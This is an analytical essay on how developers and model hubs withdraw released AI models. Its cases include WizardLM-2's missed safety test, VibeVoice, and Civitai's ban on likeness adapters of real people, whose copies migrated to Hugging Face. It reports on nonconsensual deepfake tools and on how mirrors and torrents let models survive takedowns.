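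Closing the Galactica demonstration dealt with most of the worry that students or journalists would take its fabrications for science, because those readers were using the page. It did very little about the worry that someone would flood journals with fake papers, because that person would run the weights, as Kilcher had done with GPT-4chan.

Removing Gemma from AI Studio addressed the problem Google described, which was members of the public using the wrong tool. It did little to address Blackburn's concern about false accusations. These harm their subject when other people read and believe them, which can happen in any application that runs the model. AI Studio was one such application, and probably the most embarrassing one for Google.

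Unlike the makers of WizardLM-2 in 2024, neither developer withdrew its weights. Withdrawing Galactica's might have achieved something, since the model had been public for only two days. But all language models made false statements, and withdrawal would have deprived researchers of a model they could use to study this fault, so it was reasonable for Meta to leave the files up. By the time Blackburn complained, so many copies of Gemma existed that withdrawal would have inconvenienced new users and changed little for existing applications.

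Closing a demonstration also makes a model harder for outsiders to examine. Users found Galactica's failings within two days because anyone could type in a topic and post the result. After 31 October 2025, a reporter who wanted to check whether Gemma still repeated the story about Blackburn needed an API key or a copy of the weights.

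## WizardLM-2: a developer withdraws weights within hours

When Meta closed its Galactica demonstration, it left the weights available. In April 2024 a Microsoft team withdrew the weights of a new language model, WizardLM-2, less than fourteen hours after announcing it. Other people already had copies, and the model was still easy to download more than two years later.

The team was part of Microsoft Research Asia, worked in China and specialised in fine-tuning other developers' open models on AI-written examples. WizardLM-2 was to come in three sizes, with 7 billion, 70 billion and 141 billion weights. The team built the largest, 8x22B, on Mixtral-8x22B, which the French company Mistral AI had released the week before. In the team's own human preference comparison, WizardLM-2 8x22B came slightly behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4. A developer's own test is weak evidence of quality,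 but the claim helps explain why people downloaded the model so quickly.

### From the announcement to the apology

Most of the timeline can be dated to the minute because the IDs of posts on X and comments on Hugging Face encode when they were posted.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April, 15:47 | The team announces WizardLM-2 on X; the 7B and 8x22B weights are on Hugging Face |
| 16 April, before 05:10 | The team removes the weights |
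| 16 April, 05:10 | The team apologises on X |
| 16 April, 05:31 | The team repeats the apology on Hugging Face |
| 16 April, a few hours later | Hugging Face tells users that the team's older models have gone too |
| 16 April, hour unknown | A user called alpindale uploads a copy of 8x22B |

The weights were public for at most 13 hours and 23 minutes after the announcement. The developer may have removed them well before the apology, and press accounts give the duration only as "hours". The Information, a technology news site, dated the release to Tuesday, but it was Monday 15 April in both Beijing and Seattle when the announcement went out.

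In its second apology, the team, calling itself WizardLM, replied to a user who had noticed that the weights had disappeared about twenty minutes earlier. It said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which all new models had to complete. The team said it was finishing the test quickly and would then re-release the model as soon as possible.

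An unnamed employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve any AI model before publication, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tests whether a model can do harmful things such as produce violent or disturbing content.

Microsoft had earlier described a board with a narrower role. In a submission to the British government, dated October 2023 in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, the company described a board it ran jointly with OpenAI to review frontier models that reached certain capability thresholds. A fine-tuned version of a model that anyone could already download might not have reached those thresholds. The team's reference to a new process for all new models fits the employee's account better than this earlier description does, so Microsoft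 may have widened the board's role in the meantime. The company declined to comment to 404 Media.

The decision to remove WizardLM-2 was easy because whoever ordered it only had to establish that the team had skipped a compulsory approval step. No outsider had to complain first. Hugging Face had no policy to apply to GPT-4chan and took four days to block it. But the approval rule would have worked much better if it had been enforced before the upload. The team could evidently publish from Microsoft's Hugging Face account without the board's approval. Requiring a second person to make files public would have caused only a short delay.

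### The older models go too

Hugging Face announced that the author had made private not just the new model but all of the team's open models and datasets, in both the author's account and Microsoft's. People had been downloading these models more than 100,000 times a month in total. Hugging Face warned that some demonstrations that relied on them would now fail, and said it was trying to reach the author and Microsoft to find a solution. FavTutor, a programming website, reported that GitHub and Hugging Face had removed the models themselves, but Hugging Face was in a better position to know.

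Neither the team nor Microsoft seems to have explained why the older models were also removed. The apology described toxicity testing as a requirement for new models, but several of the older ones had been public since 2023. Someone may have hidden everything first to check later which models had approval. That would have been cautious for Microsoft, but the burden fell on users of the older models.

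The older models were still missing ten days later. On 26 April, ethanc8 (2024) published a list of copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asked anyone who had others on disk to upload them. ethanc8 warned readers that they should not assume the copies matched the originals, having not checked this. Users who had been getting the files from their developer now had to trust strangers, which is less safe.

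By about the end of 2024, ten older models and two datasets were public again under a different account, WizardLM Team. WizardMath-13B, which ethanc8 had listed, was not among them. Together, the ten models had roughly 12,000 downloads a month, about an eighth of the April figure for the whole collection. Language models age quickly, so much of that drop would have happened anyway. Some users had probably also switched to mirrors or other models while the originals were unavailable.

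### Copies, hosts and derivatives

Microsoft would have had to withdraw the weights almost immediately to prevent copies. Thirteen hours is a short time for a company to notice a mistake, but it was long enough to download even the larger model. At two bytes per weight, the 8x22B model takes up about 282 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer that in a little over six hours, and a server with a connection ten times as fast needs less than forty minutes. The 7B model takes about twenty minutes on the home connection.

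404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had re-uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet. According to Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), a link to a set of mirrors apparently circulated on the WizardLM Discord channel.

The copy that alpindale uploaded on 16 April, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, became a substitute for the official page. It included the original description and instructions, so new users needed nothing from Microsoft. In July 2026 its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Even if automated systems account for many of those, the withdrawal had not made the model obscure.

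Other people built on that copy. By July 2024, FuturisticVibes had published *WizardLM-2-8x22B 8.0bpw h8 EXL2*, a version compressed to about eight bits per weight, which halves its size. The page's author claimed to have no idea what they were doing and added, "if this causes the apocalypse someone please let me know". The joke suggests that some users did not take the missing safety test seriously.

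Most people could not run the 8x22B model at home, because uncompressed it needs at least four data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The withdrawal could have restricted access considerably if the companies that rent out such machines had respected it, but they were not obliged to. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, launched WizardLM-2 at almost the moment Microsoft withdrew it, and kept it available. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", explaining that it planned to substitute better fine-tuned versions as they appeared. In 2026 Featherless (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024) still offered hosted access to alpindale's copy.

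OctoAI also observed that the withdrawal increased demand, because Reddit users wanted a model they presumed to be toxic. OctoAI sold access to the model, so it had an interest in portraying it as popular. Still, the reaction is plausible, since people could infer from the announcement of a missing test that this version might have fewer restrictions than its replacement.

The closure did have one lasting effect, on the 70B model. The team had promised that model and demonstrations of all three sizes "in the coming days", but had not uploaded the 70B weights when it removed the others. The 70B weights seem never to have become public, and Microsoft could hold them back completely because nobody outside the company had them yet.

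### OctoAI's toxicity test

OctoAI later had Vijil, a company that sells evaluations of AI systems, test the model. Vijil sent 9,900 prompts to each of three models. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of provocative text openings, from a model trained to write hostile prompts, and from human testers. A second program judged whether each answer was toxic.

The prompts fell into nine categories, including insults, threats and sexually explicit text. OctoAI published the percentage of acceptable answers in each category and an overall score for each model. The last two columns of the table below are derived from the category results.

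| Model | Overall score published by OctoAI | Average of the nine categories | Toxic answers out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 98.33 | 98.33 | 112 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, its base model | 89.46 | 89.46 | 949 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 92.93 | 98.49 | 136 |

OctoAI's overall score for Mixtral-8x7B Instruct doesn't match its category results. The score makes WizardLM-2 look more than five points better, but the two models were practically level. WizardLM-2 gave slightly fewer toxic answers in total. Mixtral-8x7B Instruct had a slightly higher average across categories because that average counts the smallest category, with 50 adversarial prompts, as much as the largest, with 2,850. WizardLM-2 failed two of those 50 prompts and the other models failed none, which is too small a difference to mean much.

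The large improvement over the base model is real but unsurprising. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so an abusive opening tends to produce an abusive continuation. Training a model to behave as an assistant usually reduces this tendency, as the results for Mixtral-8x7B Instruct suggest.

The test was also narrow. A program that detects toxic language will catch insults and obscenities, but it may pass a polite answer that explains how to commit a crime. OctoAI was selling access to the model and ended its post by inviting developers to try it, but it also published the category results that show the error in its summary. Those results are reasonable evidence that WizardLM-2 was no more abusive than a popular open model already in use, but they cannot show whether it would have passed Microsoft's test, whose criteria were not public.

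### No second release

Microsoft seems never to have published a result from its own test or released WizardLM-2 again. In July 2024 the team was still promoting the methods behind the model in a post about a new paper, but didn't mention re-releasing it. The older models came back to Hugging Face without WizardLM-2. In June 2026 Hugging Face showed no public models on the team's original account.

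By May 2025 the team had moved to the Chinese company Tencent, according to the newsletter TLDR of AI news (2025). That might explain why nobody finished the work, but the move became public more than a year after the team promised a quick test. The model may have failed the test, or Microsoft may have seen little point in approving a model people could already get elsewhere. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

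If the model failed the test, Microsoft knew of a specific danger in files that thousands of people were downloading and did not warn them. If it passed, or if nobody completed the test, Microsoft kept a probably harmless model off its official page, where it could have posted advice and corrections.

### What the open licence gave away

The team had released the 7B and 8x22B models under the Apache License 2.0, according to its announcement. This licence gives every recipient a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce, modify and distribute the work. Anyone who passes it on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. A recipient who sues over patents in the work can lose the accompanying patent rights, but no clause lets the developer recall the work because it has changed its mind.

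The licence therefore permitted people to re-upload WizardLM-2, and it permitted OctoAI to use the model commercially. Making the original page private stopped Microsoft from distributing more copies, but people who already had one kept their rights under the licence, including the right to give copies to others.

Microsoft could have argued that the licence was never valid because the team had no authority to publish without the board's approval. That would have been difficult, because the files appeared in Microsoft's official Hugging Face account and downloaders had good reason to think the company had agreed. The apology made the argument harder still, because it mentioned only a missed test and a promise to release the same model again, not a mistake in the licence.

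Copyright may be a weak basis for removal in any event, because it is unsettled whether model weights qualify for copyright. If they do not, people need no licence to copy the files, and Microsoft would have had even less to enforce. Microsoft could still have objected to someone using its name to suggest an endorsement, since the Apache licence grants no general right to use trademarks.

Microsoft could also have asked Hugging Face to use its discretion to remove the copies, regardless of the licence. As alpindale's page was still available in 2026, either Microsoft did not ask or the request failed.

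A stricter licence would have given Microsoft somewhat more leverage. The 70B model was to have Meta's Llama 2 licence, which lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks its terms and requires that user to delete the files. This would not apply to users who kept to the terms. To be able to recall a model from them too, a developer would need a licence it could end by giving notice. Such a clause might persuade a company like OctoAI to stop offering the model, but it would do little against an anonymous user who had downloaded a copy.

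### VibeVoice: removing the code and keeping some of the weights

Microsoft faced the problem again in 2025, this time after reported misuse. On 25 August it released VibeVoice, a system that turns text into conversations of up to 90 minutes with as many as four speakers. The models could imitate a voice from an audio sample. On 5 September the company announced that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft did not describe the misuse, but its list of risks includes impersonation and fraud.

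Microsoft removed the code and models about ten days after releasing them. It did not say when it discovered the misuse, so how long it took to act after that is unknown. Users had already backed up the code by the time of the announcement. The group vibevoice-community (2025) dates its backup to 4 September, after the original code and models had disappeared. It relied on Microsoft's MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material if they keep the copyright and licence notices. The MIT licence does not expressly call this permission irrevocable, as the Apache licence does, but it contains no procedure for withdrawing it either.

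Microsoft originally wrote that it had disabled the project's page until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". No developer can meet that condition for a model that people have downloaded. Microsoft later dropped the condition from the notice and stated only that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

Microsoft's choice of what to leave available is harder to understand. In August 2026 anyone could still download the smaller speech model from Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page on Hugging Face, and the company's project page linked to it. The larger 7B version was missing from that page, but users had re-uploaded it. One copy, *VibeVoice-Large*, was a duplicate of someone else's copy. Removing the code made the 1.5B model less convenient to use until people found the community version, which supplied working code for both sizes.

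The maintainers of the community version also added unofficial fine-tuning software, so Microsoft had lost control over what came with the model as well as who had it. The software let users adapt VibeVoice to a new language or voice. This has legitimate uses, but it also makes the system easier to adapt for the kind of impersonation that Microsoft listed as a risk.

Microsoft tried a more promising approach with its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied a fixed set of voices in encoded form and asked users who wanted a different voice to contact the team. The community maintainers confirmed that the new model came without voice cloning. A determined user might train that ability back in, but that takes more effort than downloading a file. The protection is less valuable because Microsoft still distributes the 1.5B model, which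 the maintainers say can clone voices.

### Mage-Flow and Lens

In July 2026 Microsoft released Mage-Flow, an image generator with 4 billion weights, and then removed it from Hugging Face. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported the release on 22 July. The main evidence for the removal is M-vdBerg's page, *Mage-Flow*. M-vdBerg had saved a copy of the model and uploaded it after the original disappeared. The page gives a date of around 30 July, which could be the date of the download or of the removal. Microsoft does not seem to have given a public reason for removing the model.

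M-vdBerg cited the MIT licence as permission to redistribute the model, but offered to remove the copy if a rights holder objected. The page also repeated Microsoft's statement that the model was for research only, although the MIT licence does not restrict the purpose of use. M-vdBerg described the files as unmodified and provided checksums, but left the original version number blank, so the checksums cannot show that the files match Microsoft's.

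People who used Mage-Flow through ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, did not need M-vdBerg's copy. ComfyUI's *Mage-Flow* documentation directs them to converted files in the Comfy-Org account and offers to run the model on ComfyUI's own cloud service. By converting the model for convenience, the program's maintainers also created a second source that Microsoft did not control.

Microsoft also withdrew an image generator, Lens, and that case shows how useful such a source can be. Microsoft had published its code and weights under the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale*. After the company removed the faster version, Lens-Turbo, SceneWorks reassembled it from public parts in its own *Lens-Turbo*. It took Microsoft's component from Comfy-Org's copy. Microsoft could not have withdrawn the other two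 parts. The one that interprets the user's text came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the one that turns the model's output into a picture came from FLUX.2, made by the German company Black Forest Labs.

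## Civitai's ban on models of real people, and their move to Hugging Face

GPT-4chan, Galactica and WizardLM-2 were single models, so whoever closed one knew which page to act on. In May 2025 the model hub Civitai banned all models made to depict real people, and it went on to delete at least 50,000 of them. Two months later more than 5,000 were available again on Hugging Face. People had been using such models to make sexual images of women without their consent, and this harm was much better documented than any that GPT-4chan's critics could cite in 2022.

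### What a likeness adapter does

A general image generator can draw a convincing imaginary person, but it reproduces few real faces well. Users can load a likeness adapter, usually a LoRA trained on photographs of one person, alongside a full image model to generate pictures of that person in whatever scene they describe.

An adapter trained only on red-carpet photographs can produce pornography if the user pairs it with a model built for pornography, because the adapter supplies the face and the full model supplies almost everything else in the image. A moderator who looks at the adapter's page may see only ordinary portraits.

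Civitai's earlier rules mainly covered what appeared on a model's page. They barred sexual images of real people from the site, but Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found that uploaders could comply by choosing modest sample pictures. People who downloaded the model file then generated images on their own computers, not on the site.

Making an adapter takes a small set of photographs and a good home computer, so the subjects were not all famous. Hawkins and colleagues found that one person whom an uploader had labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

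### How many there were before the ban

Two research groups counted these models around the end of 2024 and got similar totals by different methods. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected Civitai's records of every public model up to 19 January 2025. Of the 221,304 adapters in these records, 33,804 (about 15 per cent) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marked them as models of real people.

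Hawkins and colleagues instead searched for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four in five were also tagged "LoRA".

The two lists must overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many models twice. Both probably miss models of private people, since someone who trains an adapter on a former girlfriend has little reason to tag her as a celebrity. The models average about 433 downloads each, but nobody can see how many pictures each download led to.

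Hawkins and colleagues labelled a smaller sample of models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand to find out whom they depicted. Of the roughly 2,080 likeness models in the sample, 96 per cent depicted women. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the subjects from file names, and counted 8,243 different people after discarding uncertain cases and merging duplicates. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among women.

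Uploaders seldom stated a sexual purpose outright. About 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", and only 0.2 per cent were tagged "nude". These figures are poor evidence of how people used the models, because uploaders who stated a sexual purpose risked breaking the site's rules.

The supply was fairly concentrated. The 34,439 models came from only 2,804 accounts, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggested banning prolific uploaders, which would have slowed new uploads but left existing models on the site.

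### Why a payment company succeeded where complaints had failed

The news site 404 Media had been reporting on Civitai since 2023. When it published an investigation that December, Civitai restricted its own image generator, a hosted service separate from its model downloads, the same day. 404 Media reported that one new filter blocked prompts combining a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The filter did not affect downloaded models.

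OctoML, the cloud company that ran the generator, then stopped working with Civitai. Its OctoAI service would host WizardLM-2 a few months later. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* reports that the split came within days of the investigation. Civitai told users that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual image generation might return "as soon as tomorrow". Losing OctoML was an inconvenience, because other companies sold the same computing power.

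Payment processing was much harder to replace. Civitai sold memberships and an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spent on generating images. In its first concessions to payment companies in 2025, the site prohibited several kinds of fetish content, stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It did not yet ban models of real people.

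This did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai announced on Monday 19 May that card payments would stop that Friday, after which nobody could buy Buzz or start a membership. LA Weekly attributed the processor's decision to discomfort with AI-generated explicit material.

Civitai decided to ban models of real people three days after its card processor set a date for leaving. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, called the removal of real people "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The removal had to be finished that week. By then, celebrity models had been on the site for two and a half years, and nearly eighteen months had passed since the December 2023 investigation.

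People depicted in a model could have it removed by complaining, but only if they knew it existed. Bad press embarrassed Civitai, but the site still had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024. A payment company could cut off much of the site's income at once, without having to prove that any particular model was unlawful. Civitai also had few other payment processors to turn to. It recalled in a later post that its combination of user-made AI content and open model sharing had made "even high-risk processors nervous".

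New laws may have contributed to the ban. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited legislation in the United States and Europe, and Wagner and Cetinic read the announcement as mostly about regulatory compliance. But Civitai tied the deadline in the announcement to its payment partners.

Civitai eventually regained card payments, through the processor Stripe, on a service called Civitai Green, and credited its moderation system for this. The ban on models of real people may have helped, though the company had an interest in presenting all its moderation as a commercial success.

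### Who else the ban affected

The new rule applied to any real person in any context, including pictures suitable for children. It therefore covered a model made to satirize a politician, or one an artist had trained on his own face.

Civitai could have made an exception for people who consented, but it would then have had to check the consent. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) show why that is difficult in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, a study of the site's bounties, which are public requests offering a small payment for a model or picture. In three cases, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, after other users questioned the ethics of the request, the requester said that the pictures were of his wife, but the site gave her no way to confirm this.

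A total ban avoids this problem but also prevents some harmless use. That was probably a reasonable trade for likeness models, because so many of them depicted women who had never been asked for permission. The way the decision was made is harder to defend. The payment companies' terms also required Civitai to remove fetish content that involved no real person, and users had no say in those terms.

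Civitai's rule against models "based on a real human being" would not obviously cover every harmful model. One of the thirty most downloaded adapters on the site in January 2025 was for making people appear naked, but it did not depict anyone in particular. Wagner and Cetinic counted more than 363,000 downloads of it.

### What stayed on Civitai

In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people, nine months before it extended the policy to the whole site. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found that 323 were for depictions of real people, including 289 for women and 31 for men. Such bounties were still on the site when they wrote their paper, which appeared in January 2026.

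A request that is still online is less serious than a model that is still online, because it may be an old page that nobody deleted and doesn't prove that the file someone made in response is still available. But removing the request should have been easier than finding a disguised adapter, because the customer wrote down what they wanted.

Civitai also applied its milder measure inconsistently. The site could attach a notice to a bounty saying that only non-sexual images were allowed and that the person depicted could ask for its removal. The notice was missing from 14 per cent of the ordinary requests for real people and from 42 per cent of the explicit ones (ten of only 24).

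### How the archive got started

In May, before announcing the ban on the 22nd, Civitai indicated that payment companies were forcing it to change its content rules, and some users began to organise an archive on the chat service Discord. The announcement sped up this effort, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. By July the Discord channel had hundreds of members, and some were sharing a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

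The announcement had promised to keep banned models available "to the uploader for a short period of time". Read literally, this let only creators recover their work. But they could immediately post the files elsewhere, and so could anyone who had downloaded them earlier. The earlier warning was more useful because it came while everyone could still download everything.

Notice of a rule change gives uploaders time to save their work, and some had no copy of models they had made lawfully. For models of real people, though, Civitai could have hidden every flagged page first and then returned files on request to people who showed that they had trained a model of themselves. Archivists would still have had the models they had already downloaded, but they could not have downloaded the ones they were missing.

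After Civitai's May 2025 ban, many of its users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site, according to 404 Media (2025). In July 2025, Tensor.Art announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic models and on depictions of celebrities, again because of payment companies, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported.

Hugging Face was less exposed to pressure from payment companies. It hosts AI models of every kind, and by June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year. A payment company that objected to a few thousand files would have had to threaten a large business that was mostly unrelated to them.

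### Five thousand, out of how many?

The archivists disguised the models they uploaded to Hugging Face with names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted Civitai model to its new location.

Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media a list of deleted models. 404 Media looked up entries from the list on that website and found more than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face. The researchers' data also showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

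The figure of 5,000 is about 15 per cent of the 33,804 models flagged in January and at most 10 per cent of those deleted, but neither percentage is the share of models that survived the ban.

The January total dates from four months before the ban. Uploaders added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone, and at that rate they would have added about 11,000 more by late May. That growth explains much of the gap between 34,000 and 50,000. Different definitions may explain the rest, since Civitai could delete models that never had the flag or the tag.

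The 5,000 figure counts only models that a reporter could trace through one index to one website while the archivists were still uploading. It leaves out copies on other sites, in private chats and on people's disks, so the true number of surviving models was certainly higher. It also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how much it was used. If the archivists saved the popular models first, 5,000 models could have accounted for most of the earlier use.

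An older figure for Hugging Face is no better as a baseline. In December 2024, Hawkins and colleagues examined 5,158 image models there and identified 197 likeness models. They selected models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name and left out those with very few downloads. That search would have missed a file called "Test model", so the difference between 197 and 5,000 cannot be read as growth.

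The ban may still have reduced use considerably. A casual visitor to Civitai could once search for a name and download the result, but after May they had to know about the archive and how to search it. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that such obstacles meaningfully reduce harm even when they can't prevent it, and that model hubs are a good place for them because a few hubs serve many users.

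Historical evidence from Kamachee and colleagues supports the general point. In 2022, OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own machines, with filters, and they know of no large-scale use of it for sexual deepfakes of individuals. Stable Diffusion, released for download a few months later, became a standard tool for making them. But a filtered service differs from a free download much more than two download sites differ from each other. When Kamachee and colleagues surveyed video generators in late 2025, they searched an archive of Civitai's models that had been set up to evade moderation.

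### What Hugging Face's policy prohibits

Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's had been. Its content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. Hawkins and colleagues quote another clause that forbids content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". They concluded that every likeness model they found on Hugging Face probably broke this clause, because none of the models' pages mentioned consent.

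In July 2025, 404 Media reported that nothing in Hugging Face's policy explicitly forbade models of real people, but it did not mention the further clause. Hugging Face may have changed the text, or the reporter may have thought that a rule about "content" covers pictures but not the models that make them. Hugging Face had treated models as covered in 2023, when a co-founder cited a rule against impersonation without consent to explain the removal of two singing models of Xi Jinping.

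Much of the material broke the rule on sexual content under either reading. In the same month, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models labelled in their file names as being for pornographic images of particular women. One model produced sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. It had been on the site for almost five months, so it was there well before Civitai's ban.

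### Enforcement by list of links

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions in July 2025. More than a week after 404 Media's article, the AI policy publication Transformer found the models still available and contacted the company. Its head of communications replied that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report violations on the site or by email. She did not say whether the company was searching for such content.

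Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of the linked models. It had not banned the prolific uploaders, and a brief further search of their accounts found many more models of the same kind.

Hugging Face hosted over 1.2 million models at the time of the Oxford study by Hawkins and colleagues, too many for staff to inspect individually, but it didn't need to inspect them all to find the archive. A few accounts had uploaded much of it, and one mentioned its ties to the project in its profile. The archivists' website listed what the disguised files were.

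Wagner and Cetinic's list also included a hash for each deleted model, a short code computed from the file's contents that stays the same if the file is renamed. Hugging Face could have automatically found exact copies by checking new and existing files against these hashes, although an uploader can evade this check by altering the file slightly.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of people in or close to politics. Others depicted well-known entertainers. Most of the accounts from the previous summer still seemed to be open, but Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files, including the model of the teenage-looking actress. The company did not respond before publication.

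The report does not establish how many of these adapters came from the Civitai archive. This makes the migration harder to assess, but it matters less for assessing Hugging Face, whose policy prohibits the adapters regardless of their source.

The company was under little legal pressure to act quickly, because neither the United States nor Britain yet had a ban in force on distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes. Britain had passed one but not implemented it. Transformer noted that sharing sexual deepfakes without consent was illegal in both countries, and that making them was illegal in Britain and some US states.

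### The hosted image editors

By 2026 a person who wanted such a picture often no longer needed an adapter, because an image-editing model can alter a single uploaded photograph of a classmate or colleague. Hugging Face lets users run these models in the browser through Spaces, its cloud feature for hosting and trying out models.

For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the top nine models behind Hugging Face's leading image-editing Spaces, as the site ranked them on 25 June 2026. Researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her, and seven complied. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026).

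The test used only nine models and one request, so it was too small to give a precise rate for the whole site, but it shows that a user who started at the top of the list would have found a working tool almost at once. In a wider audit, only 3 per cent of Spaces showed any sign of output moderation, which checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Space, which recorded requests but produced no images. It was not labelled for adult use. Within a week it received 1,081 submissions, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. About 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7 per cent of the sexual requests, or about 53, concerned a minor.

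The figures count submissions rather than people, and someone who got no picture may have tried repeatedly. The visitors to one Space may also differ from those to others. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that sexual misuse was a rare by-product of ordinary photo editing.

Hugging Face has much less excuse with Spaces than with the adapters, because it can switch a Space off or require its owner to filter the pictures, and either change affects every visitor immediately. As with Galactica's demonstration, this would mainly stop people who would not run the model themselves.

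In a letter dated 30 July, two days after the findings appeared, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress asked Hugging Face what review it had applied before an image-editing Space became public. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and identified those able to produce such images. Hugging Face could run a similar test before a new Space opens, so that detection would not depend on a victim or a journalist finding the Space first.

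## Copies after removal: mirrors, converted files and takedown notices

Hugging Face can switch off a Space with one decision, but making a downloadable model unavailable requires finding and removing every copy, including those on other sites and in other file formats. If one copy is missed, anyone who knows where it is can still download it, although removing the others can make the model harder for everyone else to find.

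### The odds that a copy survives

Suppose N copies of a model are online, and a removal campaign has probability p of removing each one, independently of the others. The campaign removes all of them with probability p^N, so at least one survives with probability 1 − p^N. If p is 0.95, the chance that at least one survives is 5 per cent for one copy, 40 per cent for ten copies and 99.4 per cent for 100. Reducing the figure for 100 copies to 40 per cent would require a success rate of 99.5 per cent per copy.

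A similar calculation applies to downloads. People downloaded GPT-4chan about 1,400 times before Hugging Face blocked it. If each download had a 1 per cent chance of leading someone to share the files again, the chance that nobody would do so was 0.99^1400, which is less than one in a million. The 1 per cent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1 per cent, the chance of no re-sharing rises to about 25 per cent. One person can also download the files several times. If only 300 people made the 1,400 downloads, and each person had a 1 per cent chance of sharing the files, the chance of no re-sharing would be about 5 per cent.

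Copies on one site tend to survive or disappear together, because the host can remove all of them with a single decision, so treating their removals as independent can be misleading. If a host has a 95 per cent chance of deleting all ten copies of a model and otherwise deletes none, the chance that any survive is 5 per cent. It would be about 40 per cent if each copy independently had a 95 per cent chance of being deleted.

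The formula also gives every copy the same chance of removal. If 95 copies are on a cooperative hub and five are on private disks, the average success rate might be 95 per cent, but the model is certain to survive. News of a removal can also prompt people to make more copies, as Civitai's announcement did.

A model survives as long as one copy remains available. If a campaign removes 95 of 100 copies, the model has survived, but most of the old links to it no longer work.

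### How LLaMA got out

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 shows how a restricted model gets out and how far a copyright owner can pursue it. LLaMA was a set of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered the models on 24 February to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. Meta said it would decide case by case whether to grant access to applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories.

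A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so no single host can delete it. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, and that someone had used Meta's GitHub page to propose adding a link to one.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. In a letter that June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal, according to a summary from Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

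Better vetting would have reduced the risk, but vetting fails if even one recipient leaks the weights. If Meta had approved 1,000 applicants who each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 63 per cent. A company that wants to give that many outsiders access and keep control has to run the model itself.

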